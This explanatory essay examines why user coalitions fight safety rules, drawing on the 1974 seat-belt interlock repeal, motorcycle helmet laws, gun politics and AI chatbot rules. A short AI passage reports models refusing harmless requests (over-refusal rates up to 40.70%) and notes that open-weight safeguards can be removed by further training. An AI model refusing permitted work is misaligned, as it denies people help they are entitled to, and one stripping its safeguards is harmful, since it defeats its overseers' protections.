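# User-Autonomy Coalitions and Safety Rules: Cars, Guns, Encryption, Supplements and AI

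## What is a user-autonomy coalition?

A user-autonomy coalition is an alliance whose core members use a product and oppose a safety rule because it limits what they may do with it. Examples include motorcyclists who campaign against helmet laws, gun owners who fight mandatory locks, and programmers who resist limits on encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended reader can recover it. Lawmakers who write a safety rule usually expect opposition from manufacturers, who tend to object to the cost and will often settle for more time or a cheaper design. These concessions may not satisfy users, whose opposition may still defeat a rule that manufacturers accept.

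In 1973 US regulators began requiring a seat-belt interlock, a device that kept a new car from starting until the people in front had buckled up, even if the driver only wanted to back out of the garage. When President Gerald Ford signed the repeal in October 1974, the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974) called the system "intensely unpopular with the American motorist" and an intrusion by government into private life, though Ford also urged everyone to wear a belt.

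The carmaker had a different complaint, which was cost. In April 1971 Henry Ford II, head of the Ford Motor Company, and his colleague Lee Iacocca went to see President Nixon; PBS's *Rollover* reproduces the transcript. Ford said that federal requirements would add between $100 and perhaps $800 to the price of a car within four years, and that customers would turn to foreign makes. Iacocca put the safety equipment alone, including air bags, at about $400 a car. According to Mother Jones (1977), the company then promoted the interlock as a way to avoid the more expensive air bag, and some congressional staff believed it had also written the repeal. The staff are unnamed, but if they are right, angry drivers and the manufacturer wanted the same clause for largely unrelated reasons.

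### Who belongs to one

Users are the core of the coalition, and they are usually joined by hobbyist groups, such as riders' clubs, gun collectors, and people who build 3D printers or run AI models at home. Hobbyists are a small share of users, but they know the product well and are already in touch with each other, so they can respond to a proposed rule within days. Civil-liberties organisations join on principle. Many members of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) who defend a smoker's privacy have presumably never smoked. Firms join because the rule would cost them money or customers.

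A user-autonomy coalition differs from a trade lobby with a few customers on the platform because part of it would remain if the firms left. If nothing would remain, the campaign is astroturf, meaning that an interested party has organised and paid for what looks like spontaneous public action. The tobacco industry provides well-documented examples. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, a guide to the industry's tactics, describes front groups that cigarette companies create or fund, usually while hiding the connection. These include smokers' rights groups, which give the companies a network they can mobilise against smoking restrictions.

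### Four tests of independence from industry

Funding is the easiest link between coalition members to trace, but also the easiest to read too much into. In 1988 the cigarette maker Philip Morris gave the ACLU's national office a three-year grant of $75,000 a year for its work on civil liberties in the workplace, according to a letter quoted in *Should Employers Be Permitted not to Hire Smokers?* At the time, the ACLU was campaigning for laws to stop employers from rejecting smokers. The grant shows that Philip Morris valued this work, but not that the ACLU, which treated smoking as a private matter, would have kept quiet without the money.

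The members of a users' group should be people who use the product. *The Policy Dystopia Model*, an analysis of the tobacco industry's political methods, describes how the companies recruit supporters who need not be smokers, starting with their own staff, then growers and wholesalers, then restaurants, bars and petrol stations with sales at stake. The *Global survey of consumer organizations advocating for safer nicotine products* reports that advocates for e-cigarettes and similar products are usually former smokers who quit by switching to them. These former smokers are a real constituency, even though many in tobacco control suspect that manufacturers want the new products to keep customers addicted.

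**Who sets the demands?** A group with genuine members can still campaign for a bill that a company drafted. For example, the sponsor of New Hampshire's law protecting smokers from employers said that a Philip Morris lobbyist had brought the bill forward. Influence can also run the other way. *The Policy Dystopia Model* counts more than 50 alliances between tobacco companies and organisations with no business tie to tobacco. The two sides shared only an argument about something like freedom or fair taxation, and the company had to take up the organisation's agenda to win its support.

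**Does the group ever act against the industry's wishes?** It might boycott a manufacturer, sue one, or support a rule that manufacturers oppose. Of the four tests, this is the hardest to fake, because a firm would have to fund action against its own interests. Constant agreement with the industry is weaker evidence that a group is a front, since the interests of users and makers may always have matched. A group's name is not evidence either way. An organisation called Consumer Alert was among the petitioners on the carmakers' side in the 1983 US Supreme Court case on automatic crash protection, though this does not prove that it was a front.

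Most real coalitions pass some of these tests and fail others. Campaigning costs money, and the company that sells a product usually has the most to spend on campaigns about it. Companies look for allies because the public discounts what they say about their own products; *The Policy Dystopia Model* describes outside groups as a more credible platform for the same arguments. Users often want exactly what the seller wants on the one question before the legislature, and accept help without asking much about it. The ACLU's work for smokers does badly on money, has a mixed result on who set the demands, and does well on whether the organisation had a purpose of its own. Labelling it "grassroots" or "front" would hide most of these differences. It is more useful to ask whether the users would have fought without the company's help, and how far they would have got.

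### Device locks, conduct rules and who makes them

The sociologist Bruno Latour opened *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992) by describing how, in a bad mood one morning, he decided to break the law by driving without his seat belt. His car normally would not start until he had fastened it. He could choose to break the law and risk a fine, but the car would flash a light and sound an alarm.

Conduct rules and device locks are both safety mandates, meaning binding requirements that a government or a provider imposes and justifies as a way to prevent harm. A conduct rule, such as a seat belt or helmet law, tells people what to do. With a device lock, such as an interlock, the maker builds the mandate into the product, so that the product will not work, or will not do a certain job, unless the user meets a condition.

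Most people encounter a conduct rule only when a police officer stops them, and an officer can overlook a trip of ten yards. A device lock applies every time, so it also irritates people who would have complied. It puts the cost of compliance on manufacturers too, which gives them a reason to join the users. Skilled owners can try to defeat the lock. If it is mechanical, each owner must do that separately or find someone who can, but if it is software, one person can remove it and give copies to everybody else.

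Governments write most of the rules for cars and guns, but the companies that run AI chatbots write many of the rules for those services. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that the classifiers that screen requests to its Fable 5.1 model for dangerous uses would "continue to block some benign or borderline uses". It attributed this wider margin to the model's greater skill at computer attacks.

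The free-speech guarantee in the American constitution binds governments but not private companies, so a user who dislikes a rule of this kind can only complain, cancel or switch to a rival. The fourth test of independence is also easier to pass because the users' opponent is a firm, but a competitor with a less restricted product may still be behind the complaint.

### Paternalism and harm to others

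Users who oppose a rule commonly say that the risk is theirs to take. The classic defence of that position is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others; a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". On this view, a paternalistic rule, one meant to protect users from their own choices, is illegitimate however well it works. A rule against third-party harm, which is harm to people other than the user, can be legitimate, though Mill added that such harm does not always justify interference.

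Mill knew that people who harm themselves usually harm others too. A man who drinks his wages, for example, hurts his children. Mill held that society may punish the breach of a definite duty, here the duty to support a family, and may step in wherever there is "a definite risk of damage" to someone else. But he thought society should tolerate vaguer injuries to itself for the sake of freedom. This leaves room for dispute about motorcyclists who ride without helmets, because a public hospital may have to pay to treat their head injuries. Defenders of helmet laws call that damage to others, while riders call it the sort of remote cost that Mill told society to bear.

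Mill's discussion of poisons fits guns, encryption and AI better, because all of these have innocent and criminal uses. He wrote that the state could ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but a ban would also affect people who buy it for useful purposes. He accepted a warning label and a register in which the seller would record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because it would make poison more expensive for all legitimate buyers and sometimes impossible to get. Mill also warned that almost any freedom can, with some fairness, be described as making some crime easier.

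Mill also held that prohibiting a product wrongs the buyer, not the seller. Trade affects other people, so society may in principle regulate it, and Mill thought the liquor dealer's interest in heavy drinking was a good reason to restrict dealers. By this reasoning, a driver whose ignition is locked has a claim of liberty, while Henry Ford II, with his figures, can only argue about whether the policy is worth its cost. Firms can therefore gain from allies who can make the liberty claim that firms cannot make for themselves.

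The philosopher Sarah Conly gives a modern reply in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that respect for people's choices rests on the belief that they are good at choosing the means to their own ends, and that psychology has shown they often are not. If someone were about to drink antifreeze, thinking it was a sports drink, any decent person would grab his arm, even if he had been told what it was and did not believe it. Conly holds that many everyday choices, including smoking, are essentially the same, and that the law should step in when an error in thinking leads to grave harm. Most people already accept prescription requirements for medicine and compulsory seat belts, and she sees no principled line between these and further measures. She would judge each measure by weighing its benefits against its drawbacks.

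Mill gives an example similar to the antifreeze case. If a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. Mill and Conly disagree about what may be done once the man has been warned and the fall is only a risk. Mill thinks only the man himself can then judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Conly replies that warnings often fail to sink in, and that people "sort of know" the danger without grasping it. She grants that many riders without helmets are well aware that they are more likely to be gravely injured. Her case for a helmet law is strong for those among them who have misjudged the odds, but the law also applies to those who have judged the odds correctly and still prefer to ride without a helmet.

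Conly's own test also gives the coalitions a basis for argument, because it counts a rule's psychological burden against the rule. Defenders of a device that millions of drivers loathe must therefore take that loathing into account, even when the device saves lives.

### The AI terms

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an answer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* notes, however, that openness comes in degrees, since a developer may publish the weights with little documentation or under a restrictive licence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern such models, stresses that developers cannot recall weights after release and that users can remove the safeguards by further training.

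Over-refusal is when a model declines a harmless request, typically because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, most of them now old, and found that the models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. How often a model refused harmless requests had almost no relation to how often it complied with harmful ones. The most restrictive model still produced unsafe content for 11.70% of the harmful prompts. A user's complaint about needless refusals is therefore not necessarily a complaint about safety.

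### Why these products

Cars, motorcycles, guns, encryption, dietary supplements and AI models differ in ways that ought to matter. Helmet laws mainly protect the rider, while gun laws mainly protect other people. Limits on supplements threatened a large industry's sales, so it is unclear how independent of the industry its customers were, whereas a carmaker was among the sponsors of the seat-belt interlock. Encryption software, like open-weight AI models, can be copied by anyone and can't be recalled. AI combines most of these features, since the same chatbot may refuse one request to protect the person asking and another to protect strangers.

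The cases are mostly American. The United States has a constitutional right to bear arms, courts that can strike down statutes, and states that write their own traffic and gun laws, and each of these gives an organised minority another way to oppose safety rules. A tactic that worked on Congress may not work in a country where the government controls the legislature and no court can strike down the legislature's laws.

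## Why can a minority of users defeat a rule most people support?

In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the US Senate failed to pass an amendment extending background checks on gun buyers. Polls showed that about 90% of Americans supported wider checks. President Obama said that opponents were outnumbered but kept their attention on the subject at election time. He was describing issue intensity, or how strongly a person's vote, money or time depends on one issue.

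Senate procedure also helped the opponents. Fifty-four of the 100 senators voted for the amendment, but it needed 60 votes, so opponents could block it without the support of most senators or most voters.

### Counting votes by intensity

Suppose a district has 1,000 voters, of whom 700 favour a safety rule and 300 oppose it. Suppose also that 5% of the supporters and 25% of the opponents will vote on that issue alone, while everyone else will vote on other things, such as the economy or the candidates' parties. A politician who backs the rule gains 35 votes (5% of 700) and loses 75 (25% of 300), a net loss of 40 despite siding with the majority.

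Backing a rule loses votes whenever the opponents' advantage in intensity exceeds the supporters' advantage in numbers. Here the supporters are about 2.3 times as numerous and the opponents are five times as intense. With 900 supporters and 100 opponents, the opponents would have to be more than nine times as intense, which is unlikely. When a rule with 90% support fails, other causes probably contribute, such as a 60-vote threshold or support that shrinks once opponents make their case.

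The example also overstates the minority's power by assuming the politician could win every single-issue voter. If 50 of the 75 opponents would never have voted for this politician, backing the rule loses only 25 votes and still gains 35.

### The senators who changed their votes

Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019) built a formal model of this trade-off in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*. An elected politician serves a two-period term and faces re-election at the end of it. She wants to stay in office, but she also has views of her own. In each period she votes on an issue that most voters do not care about intensely. Minorities on either side do, and one may be larger or more intense than the other.

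A legislator who disagrees with the stronger minority may vote her own view early in the term and the minority's view as the election approaches. This happens only if the minority is of intermediate size. She can ignore a very small minority throughout the term, and she votes with a very large one from the start. She also has no reason to switch if she is retiring, if her seat is safe, or if two equally strong minorities cancel each other out.

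The US Senate is a good place to look for this pattern because senators serve six-year terms and a third of them face election every two years. The researchers could therefore compare votes on the same bill by senators who were closer to or further from an election, and follow individual senators' votes over time. They used party as a stand-in for personal conviction, assuming that Democrats favour gun control and Republicans oppose environmental regulation.

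On gun bills between 1994 and 2012, the chance that a Democratic senator would take the pro-gun side was 7 to 8.5 percentage points higher in the final third of a six-year term than before it. The estimate was about 10 points when comparing each senator's votes over time. Republicans, who already agreed with gun owners, did not change. On environmental bills, it was Republicans who changed, becoming about 2 points more likely to vote for protection late in their terms. Neither party's voting shifted late in the term on abortion, where both sides have committed single-issue voters.

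Democratic senators who were retiring or held safe seats showed no significant shift on guns. These groups are small and their estimates imprecise, so a modest shift could have gone undetected. Democrats in states with a moderate number of gun-magazine subscribers did shift, while those in states with very few or very many did not. The results would have counted against the explanation if retiring senators had shifted as much as the rest, or if senators had shifted on abortion.

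Early in their terms, Republicans were about 43 percentage points more likely than Democrats to vote the pro-gun way. An approaching election closed between a sixth and a fifth of that gap, so party still accounted for most of the difference. The environmental result shows that an intense minority can also favour safety over liberty, because there it wanted more regulation.

Bouton and colleagues doubt that money explains these votes, because lobbying spending on gun regulation was only about 2% of that on finance and insurance, or on health. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since a small sum can have a large effect if the other side spends even less.

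### Why most supporters stay quiet

The model takes the two sides' intensity as given. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) offers a reason why most people with a stake in a policy do nothing about it. The defeat of a rule is a collective good, meaning that everyone in the group benefits whether or not they helped. A self-interested member of a large group will therefore leave the work to others. As the group grows, each member's share of the gain shrinks, any one member is less likely to gain enough to pay for the campaign alone, and the group costs more to organise.

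Suppose a rule will cost five manufacturers $10 million each and a million owners $50 each, so that each group stands to lose $50 million. If a $2 million campaign is certain to stop the rule, any one manufacturer would profit by paying for all of it. No owner would, and an owner who sends $20 makes no noticeable difference to the result. Olson called a group like the manufacturers "privileged" and one like the owners "latent".

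Olson's argument, which people often cite to explain why intense minorities win, explains the trade lobby far better than it explains the users. Drivers and gun owners number in the millions, so by his reasoning they should be as silent as the people the rule would protect. He explained how large groups organise through selective incentives, which are rewards that go only to members or penalties that fall only on those who do not contribute. American veterans' organisations attract members with clubs, bars, companionship and group insurance, and Olson treated their lobbying power as a by-product of these services. Riders' clubs and shooting ranges fit the same account. People join for the riding or the training, and once the club exists it is easy to ask them all to write to a legislator.

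The people a safety rule protects seldom have anything similar. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on interest groups, gives the example of future victims of gun violence, who cannot organise because they do not yet know they will be victims.

Olson wrote that the National Farmers Organization would tend to refute his theory if it ever succeeded without violence or other selective incentives. The organization offered its members no business services and asked farmers to hold back their produce to raise prices. Its attempts had all failed when he wrote. For user coalitions, the equivalent would be a campaign that drew money and labour for years from people who got nothing personal in return. Olson accepted that some people work for lost causes, and thought psychology might explain them better than economics.

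### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson asked how widely a rule's costs and benefits are spread. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's book *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sets out the four resulting kinds of politics. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| | Many people gain | A few people gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people pay** | Majoritarian politics (a general state pension) | Client politics (a tax break for one industry) |
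| **A few people pay** | Entrepreneurial politics (pollution limits on factories) | Interest-group politics (a dispute between unions and employers) |

In Wilson's scheme, most safety rules for manufacturers belong under entrepreneurial politics. The firms know what they will lose, the public barely notices what it will gain, and the rule passes only if some campaigner or politician rouses the public. Rules that burden users are harder to classify. The seat-belt interlock burdened and protected nearly all drivers, so under Wilson's scheme we would expect general opinion to settle the matter, and general opinion was hostile. A compulsory gun lock burdens gun owners, who are a minority, for the benefit of a wider public, so a determined minority should have its best chance of defeating this kind of rule. If minorities were equally successful against rules that burden everyone, Wilson's scheme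 would be of little use here.

A paternalistic rule is hard to fit into the scheme because the same people bear the costs and get the benefits. A helmet law costs riders some freedom and protects their heads, and riders differ on which of these they count. DeLong reports a related objection from the law professor Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when, as is common, nobody knows in advance how the costs and benefits will fall. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* goes further and sorts issues by which side has organised instead of by costs and benefits, on the ground that politics itself decides who ends up bearing the costs. That makes the scheme easier to apply but less useful as an explanation, because it leaves open why one side organised in the first place.

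Wilson also noticed that officials fear ridicule almost as much as disaster, because a rule that is easy to mock turns people who had no interest in the agency into opponents. An intense minority can use one silly detail to recruit such people. The US workplace-safety regulator got into more trouble for requiring split toilet seats, and for a booklet warning farmers that manure is slippery, than for any of its more important actions.

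### Where the intensity comes from

Psychological reactance may help explain why a person would care so much about a helmet or a trigger lock. In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when people believe they are free to do something and that freedom is threatened or removed, they feel an urge to get it back and want the forbidden option more than before. The urge is stronger when the freedom matters more to them and when the threat is more serious.

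Michael Mazis and colleagues tested the idea on ordinary shoppers after a ban on phosphate detergents in the Miami area. They reported in 1973 that Miami housewives rated phosphate detergents as more effective than did housewives in Tampa, where the products were still on sale.

Reactance depends on having had the freedom that a rule removes, so a rule that takes away an existing habit should provoke more resistance than the same rule applied to a new product. Exempting current owners should reduce that resistance. The motorcyclists who won the repeal of helmet laws in many American states offer a possible test. If riders who grew up under a helmet law fought it as hard as those who remembered riding without one, something other than reactance would have to explain their opposition.

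Group identity may be one reason. In *This is how the NRA politically weaponized its membership* (Good Authority, 2017), a summary of his research, the political scientist Matthew Lacombe argues that the National Rifle Association (NRA), the most prominent American gun organisation, spent decades turning gun ownership into a social identity that it could then call on. He read every editorial in the association's main magazine from 1930 to 2008 and found that nearly three-quarters presented gun regulation as an attack on who gun owners are. The editorials described owners as law-abiding, patriotic and self-reliant, and set them against politicians, lawyers and the media.

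Lacombe then read letters about gun control in four newspapers over the same years. Nearly two-thirds of the pro-gun letters used the same kind of language. Far fewer than half of the pro-regulation letters did, and those that did usually used it to cast the NRA as the villain. Supporters of regulation shared an opinion but showed little sign of belonging to a community.

The editorials and letters could resemble each other because the NRA shaped its members or because it printed what they already thought. The timing gives some support to Lacombe's view that the NRA shaped them. Gun Culture 2.0's *On “The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners” by the National Rifle Association* (2020), which discusses his journal article, reports that the flattering descriptions appeared in the editorials before they appeared in the letters. Lacombe also notes that NRA members are more likely than other gun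 owners to contact officials, but this is weaker evidence because the most enthusiastic owners are the most likely to join.

Lacombe, Howat and Rothschild (2019), in *Gun Ownership as a Social Identity*, used two surveys to measure how strongly people identified as gun owners. People with a stronger identity were more likely to have contact with the NRA and take part in gun-related social activities. Identity also predicted how much people cared about gun policy and how ready they were to act against regulation, independently of whether they owned a gun. This is hard to explain if people are only protecting their property. The identity explanation would be weaker if, among owners, a rule's practical burden predicted opposition and identity did not improve the prediction.

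Identity may also provide the selective incentive that Olson's theory needs, since a member who writes to a senator gets the satisfaction of standing up for people like himself. Olson distrusted this kind of explanation because counting a feeling of moral worth as a reward makes every action rational by definition, so no evidence can refute the theory.

### Leaving or complaining

How angry users respond depends partly on whether they can go elsewhere. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes exit, when dissatisfied customers or members leave, from voice, when they stay and press for change. Easy exit tends to weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, are often the first to leave. Loyalty keeps some of them from leaving, and the threat that they might still go gives their complaints more weight.

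When a government mandate covers every new product, buyers can't avoid it by switching brands. In 1974 drivers who hated the interlock could not buy a new car of any make without one, so those who minded most had every reason to complain to Congress. When a single company imposes a rule, its unhappiest customers can buy from a rival, and their anger may never become a campaign. Hirschman's argument therefore suggests that government mandates will provoke more organised opposition than company rules, but less when they leave a lawful alternative. Gun owners have used exit as a form of voice by boycotting manufacturers.

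This view has trouble explaining loud protest by customers who could easily switch. Loyalty can explain some of it, as researchers have suggested of #Keep4o, a campaign by ChatGPT users against the withdrawal of a model they were attached to. But if loyalty is used to explain every such case, the theory no longer rules anything out.

### Intense minorities that lose

Famous victories make intense minorities look stronger than they are, because few people study the groups that cared deeply but failed. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* compares the NRA with Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest against banks and inequality. Many of Occupy's members were furious and made real sacrifices, but they rejected leaders and could not agree on demands that a legislator might meet. The chapter concludes that the movement had no effect on public policy. Olson also listed migrant farm workers among the groups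 without a lobby, though their needs were as urgent as anyone's.

A majority can also win without organising if politicians expect it to start paying attention. Olson conceded this in a 1971 appendix, after the economist Richard Wagner pointed out that office-seekers may propose laws for consumers or farm workers just to win their votes. But this works only if voters can tell which politician was responsible, and a legislator who blocks a bill in committee is harder to blame than one who votes against it in public.

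The majority should do best in a referendum, where it only has to vote. Olson quoted Samuel Johnson's remark that the English would not give twenty shillings to restore the exiled Stuart kings, but would do it by twenty to one if a mere vote were enough. Bouton and colleagues are less confident, because someone has to pay to put a question on the ballot, and single-issue voters are more willing both to pay and to turn out.

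Intensity can also shift. Since the Senate data ended in 2012, repeated mass shootings have brought many more supporters of gun regulation into the debate, and in 2022 Congress passed a law that included tighter checks on gun buyers under 21. In the district of 1,000 voters, a small change would be enough. If 11% of the rule's supporters voted on it alone, instead of 5%, the politician who backed it would gain 77 votes and lose 75.

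## Why did drivers and motorcyclists beat some safety rules and lose to others?

The police record road deaths whether or not a safety rule is in force, so researchers can measure what happens after users defeat one. Americans have fought over seat belts, motorcycle helmets and, most recently, devices that detect drunk drivers. The outcomes depended largely on what each rule made people put up with every day, who else was in danger, and whether anyone had organised its opponents.

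### The interlock on 1974 cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, originally wanted passive restraints, chiefly air bags, which protect people without any action on their part, rather than ignition locks. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of devices that encourage belt use, carmakers could from January 1972 fit either passive protection for frontal crashes at up to 30 miles per hour, or a light and buzzer that came on if the driver put the car in gear without wearing a belt. Nearly all chose the buzzer. Drivers silenced it by leaving the belt buckled behind them or knotting it so that it could not retract.

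Chrysler and other carmakers challenged NHTSA's passive-restraint rule in a federal appeals court. Late in 1972, the court upheld the agency's power to require passive restraints but held that it had described its crash-test dummy too loosely for the test to be objective. With air bags delayed, NHTSA turned to the interlock as a stopgap. The interlock rule took effect on August 15, 1973, for the 1974 models.

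The interlock was designed to prevent the two tricks people had used to get around the buzzer. A sensor in the seat detected an occupant, and the engine would start only if the belt was pulled more than four inches from its stowed position or buckled. People had to sit down before buckling up, so leaving the belt fastened behind the seat no longer worked. However, a bag of groceries or a dog could also trigger the sensor.

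Before it issued the rule, NHTSA had funded only one comparison, which used rental cars. Renters wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, about 50% in cars with a light and buzzer, and 56% in cars with an interlock. On these figures, the interlock added little to the buzzer. But renters rarely tamper with rental cars, and a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

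Owners behaved differently. A 1975 study observed drivers at 138 sites in and around six American cities.

| Model year and device | Lap and shoulder belt | Lap belt only | Any belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, interlock | 48% | 11% | 59% |
| 1973, light and buzzer | 7% | 21% | 28% |
| 1972, light and buzzer | | | 25% |
| 1972, no device | | | 23% |

In cars that people owned, the buzzer had almost no effect on belt use, while the interlock roughly doubled it. Some of the increase may have come from the belt design, because 1974 models had the shoulder belt permanently joined to the lap belt, while many earlier cars had a separate shoulder belt that people ignored. A NHTSA study in 19 cities found a similar increase, from about 28% to about 67%. Belt use then fell as owners disconnected the interlock or found ways around it.

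Owners wrote to their representatives to oppose the device, in large numbers by the members' own accounts, though no drivers' association ran the campaign. In August 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 for an amendment by Louis Wyman, a New Hampshire Republican, to end the requirement. These drivers were most of the public, so they could win without the intensity that a minority needs. The rule's defenders also had few sympathetic victims to point to, because a seat belt mainly protects the person wearing it.

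The White House papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974) set out the terms of the law that President Ford signed that October. NHTSA had 60 days to rewrite its standard so that it neither required nor accepted, as a way to comply, an interlock or a buzzer that sounded beyond the first eight seconds after the driver turned the key. A future air-bag standard would need a public hearing, and Congress would then have 60 days to veto it. The law also forbade dealers and garages to remove federally required safety equipment but exempted interlocks and buzzers, so an owner who already had an interlock could pay a mechanic to disconnect it.

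The limit on buzzers probably did more lasting damage to belt use than the ban on interlocks. NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. When researchers fitted rental cars in Phoenix with an eight-second version, 13.1% of drivers left the airport wearing lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% in cars with no reminder. In 2004, the Transportation Research Board reported that it could find no evidence behind the choice of eight seconds, which was still the standard. Congress did not lift the limit on buzzers until 2012.

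### Did Ford write the repeal?

The claim that Ford drafted the repeal rests on a 1977 Mother Jones report that cited unnamed congressional staff. Ford had a motive, but it depended on a second clause in the law. The company had promoted the interlock because it kept air bags away, and if Congress had only banned interlocks, NHTSA's obvious next step would have been to require air bags. The same section of the 1974 law addressed that risk by giving Congress a veto over any passive-restraint standard. A carmaker would have wanted the two clauses together, but Mother Jones mentioned only the interlock ban and credited its passage to lobbyists' good timing.

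Even if the industry wrote one section of the bill, it did not control the others, which suited carmakers much less. They required carmakers to repair safety defects free of charge and to substantiate any complaint about what a safety standard would cost, and they gave NHTSA the power to issue subpoenas. The Department of Transportation, which had imposed the interlock, advised the president to sign the bill, calling the interlock section "the most favorable compromise that was attainable".

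Owners were disconnecting the interlock long before Congress acted, which is evidence of public anger that does not depend on anonymous staff. The House margin is also hard to explain by lobbying, because one company's lobbyists do not usually win seven votes in eight. Drivers would probably have defeated the interlock without help. If Ford did help, its help more likely explains the air-bag veto, which few drivers had asked for. In a 1978 national survey, twice as many people preferred automatic crash protection as preferred rules forcing people to buckle up.

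### How belt laws got through

That survey made belt laws look hopeless, and only a quarter of the people questioned said they wore a belt all or most of the time. But by 1992, state laws requiring belts covered 93% of Americans. Carmakers had changed sides after the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered them in 1984 to phase in automatic protection, starting with the 1987 models. She said she might drop the order if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by April 1989. The industry set up a group called Traffic Safety Now and lobbied state legislatures heavily. The states missed the threshold, so the industry ended up with both the laws and the air bags.

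In 1986 voters in Massachusetts and Nebraska repealed their new belt laws by referendum, and Massachusetts did not get a lasting one until 1994. But in most states the opposition never came close to the revolt of 1974. Belt laws regulated drivers' conduct, so a car still started with the belt unfastened, and in most states the police could ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. People who disliked the law could mostly ignore it, so few would join a campaign against it.

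This leniency reduced belt use. In 2002 it was 80% in places where police could stop a driver for the belt alone and 69% in the rest. The Transportation Research Board credits the gains of the 1990s to states that tightened their laws after most drivers were already used to wearing belts, and then advertised the enforcement heavily. An interlock, by contrast, required belt use on every trip from the first day, when most people did not wear belts.

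### Motorcyclists and the helmet laws

The riders who opposed helmet laws had clubs, magazines and rallies, and they fought the laws for decades. The standard history, Marian Moser Jones and Ronald Bayer's *Paternalism and Its Discontents* (2007), begins with the Highway Safety Act of 1966, which let the federal government withhold highway money from states that did not require helmets. To keep the money, almost all states had adopted laws covering every rider by 1975, though California was the most important exception.

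Riders first challenged helmet laws in court, where they mostly lost. The American Motorcycle Association won a ruling against Michigan's law in 1968, and the Illinois supreme court struck down that state's law the following year, but Michigan soon passed another and judges elsewhere generally sided with the states. In 1972 a federal court in Massachusetts rejected the claim that a rider without a helmet risks only himself, writing that after a crash "society picks the person up off the highway" and takes him to a public hospital. This was a legal version of the dispute over what Mill meant by harm to others.

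Riders did better in politics. In the early 1970s people at the biker magazine *Easyriders* founded ABATE, originally "A Brotherhood Against Totalitarian Enactments". It grew into a loose network of state groups, many of which later adopted milder names; Pennsylvania's became American Bikers Active Towards Education. Members paid dues, raised money at rallies and charity rides, offered safety training, and turned up at state capitols in large numbers. When the Department of Transportation moved in 1975 to penalise the last states without a full helmet law, riders lobbied Congress, which in 1976 ended the department's power to withhold money over helmets.

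More than half the states repealed or weakened their helmet laws within about four years, and motorcyclist deaths rose from 3,312 in 1976 to 5,144 in 1980. Part of the increase came from more people riding. In a 1980 study, Geoffrey Watson and colleagues allowed for that by comparing each state that changed its law with nearby states that did not. They found that deaths typically rose by almost 40% after a repeal.

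Congress tried a gentler version in 1991, making states that did not have both a helmet law and a belt law move some of their road-building money into safety programmes. Riders' groups campaigned against the penalty, and Congress dropped it in 1995 in the same law that ended the national speed limit. Texas and Arkansas weakened their helmet laws in 1997, and Kentucky, Louisiana, Florida, Pennsylvania and Michigan followed over the next fifteen years. By 2024 only 17 states required every rider to wear a helmet.

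Once the federal pressure ended, riders could fight helmet laws one state at a time. A helmet law physically burdens a small group of people on every ride, and many of them see riding as part of who they are. Most voters never notice the law. These are close to the textbook conditions for an intense minority to win. Hospitals and insurers opposed the riders, but few of the people they spoke for had ever based a vote on helmet laws.

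ABATE is also fairly independent of industry. Its members and officers ride, and it chose its own demands. A helmet law doesn't change how motorcycles are built, so the most manufacturers stand to lose is sales to any riders it puts off. Industry money was easier to see among the opponents of repeal. *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law*, an article on the politics of that state's 2003 repeal, names the American Insurance Association among those who opposed it, warning about lost productivity and medical costs.

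Reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that someone has removed, only partly explains the riders' persistence. Michigan required helmets from 1969 until it relaxed the law in 2012, so many of the riders who pressed for the change must have been too young to have ridden there legally without one, though they could do so in Ohio or Indiana. The clubs most likely passed the grievance on to them.

### What the repeals did

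In July 2000 Florida exempted riders aged 21 and over from its helmet law if they carried at least $10,000 of medical insurance. In an evaluation for NHTSA, Robert Ulmer and Veronika Northrup (2005) found that deaths rose 81%, from 515 in 1997–1999 to 933 in 2001–2003. Hospital admissions for head injuries rose by more than 80% in the 30 months after the change, and a $10,000 policy would have covered the bills of fewer than a quarter of those patients. Deaths among riders under 21, whom the law still covered, nearly tripled. Police cannot check a passing rider's age or insurance, so exempting some riders makes the rule hard to enforce against the rest.

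Riders correctly replied that Florida had many more motorcycles on the road by then. Sergey Kyrychenko and Anne McCartt (2006) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, accounted for this by counting deaths per 1,000 riders involved in crashes. More riding brings more crashes as well as more deaths, so growth in riding should leave this rate roughly unchanged. The rate rose by about a quarter, from 30.8 in 1998–1999 to 38.8 in 2001–2002. The researchers estimated that the old law would have prevented 117 deaths over the two later years.

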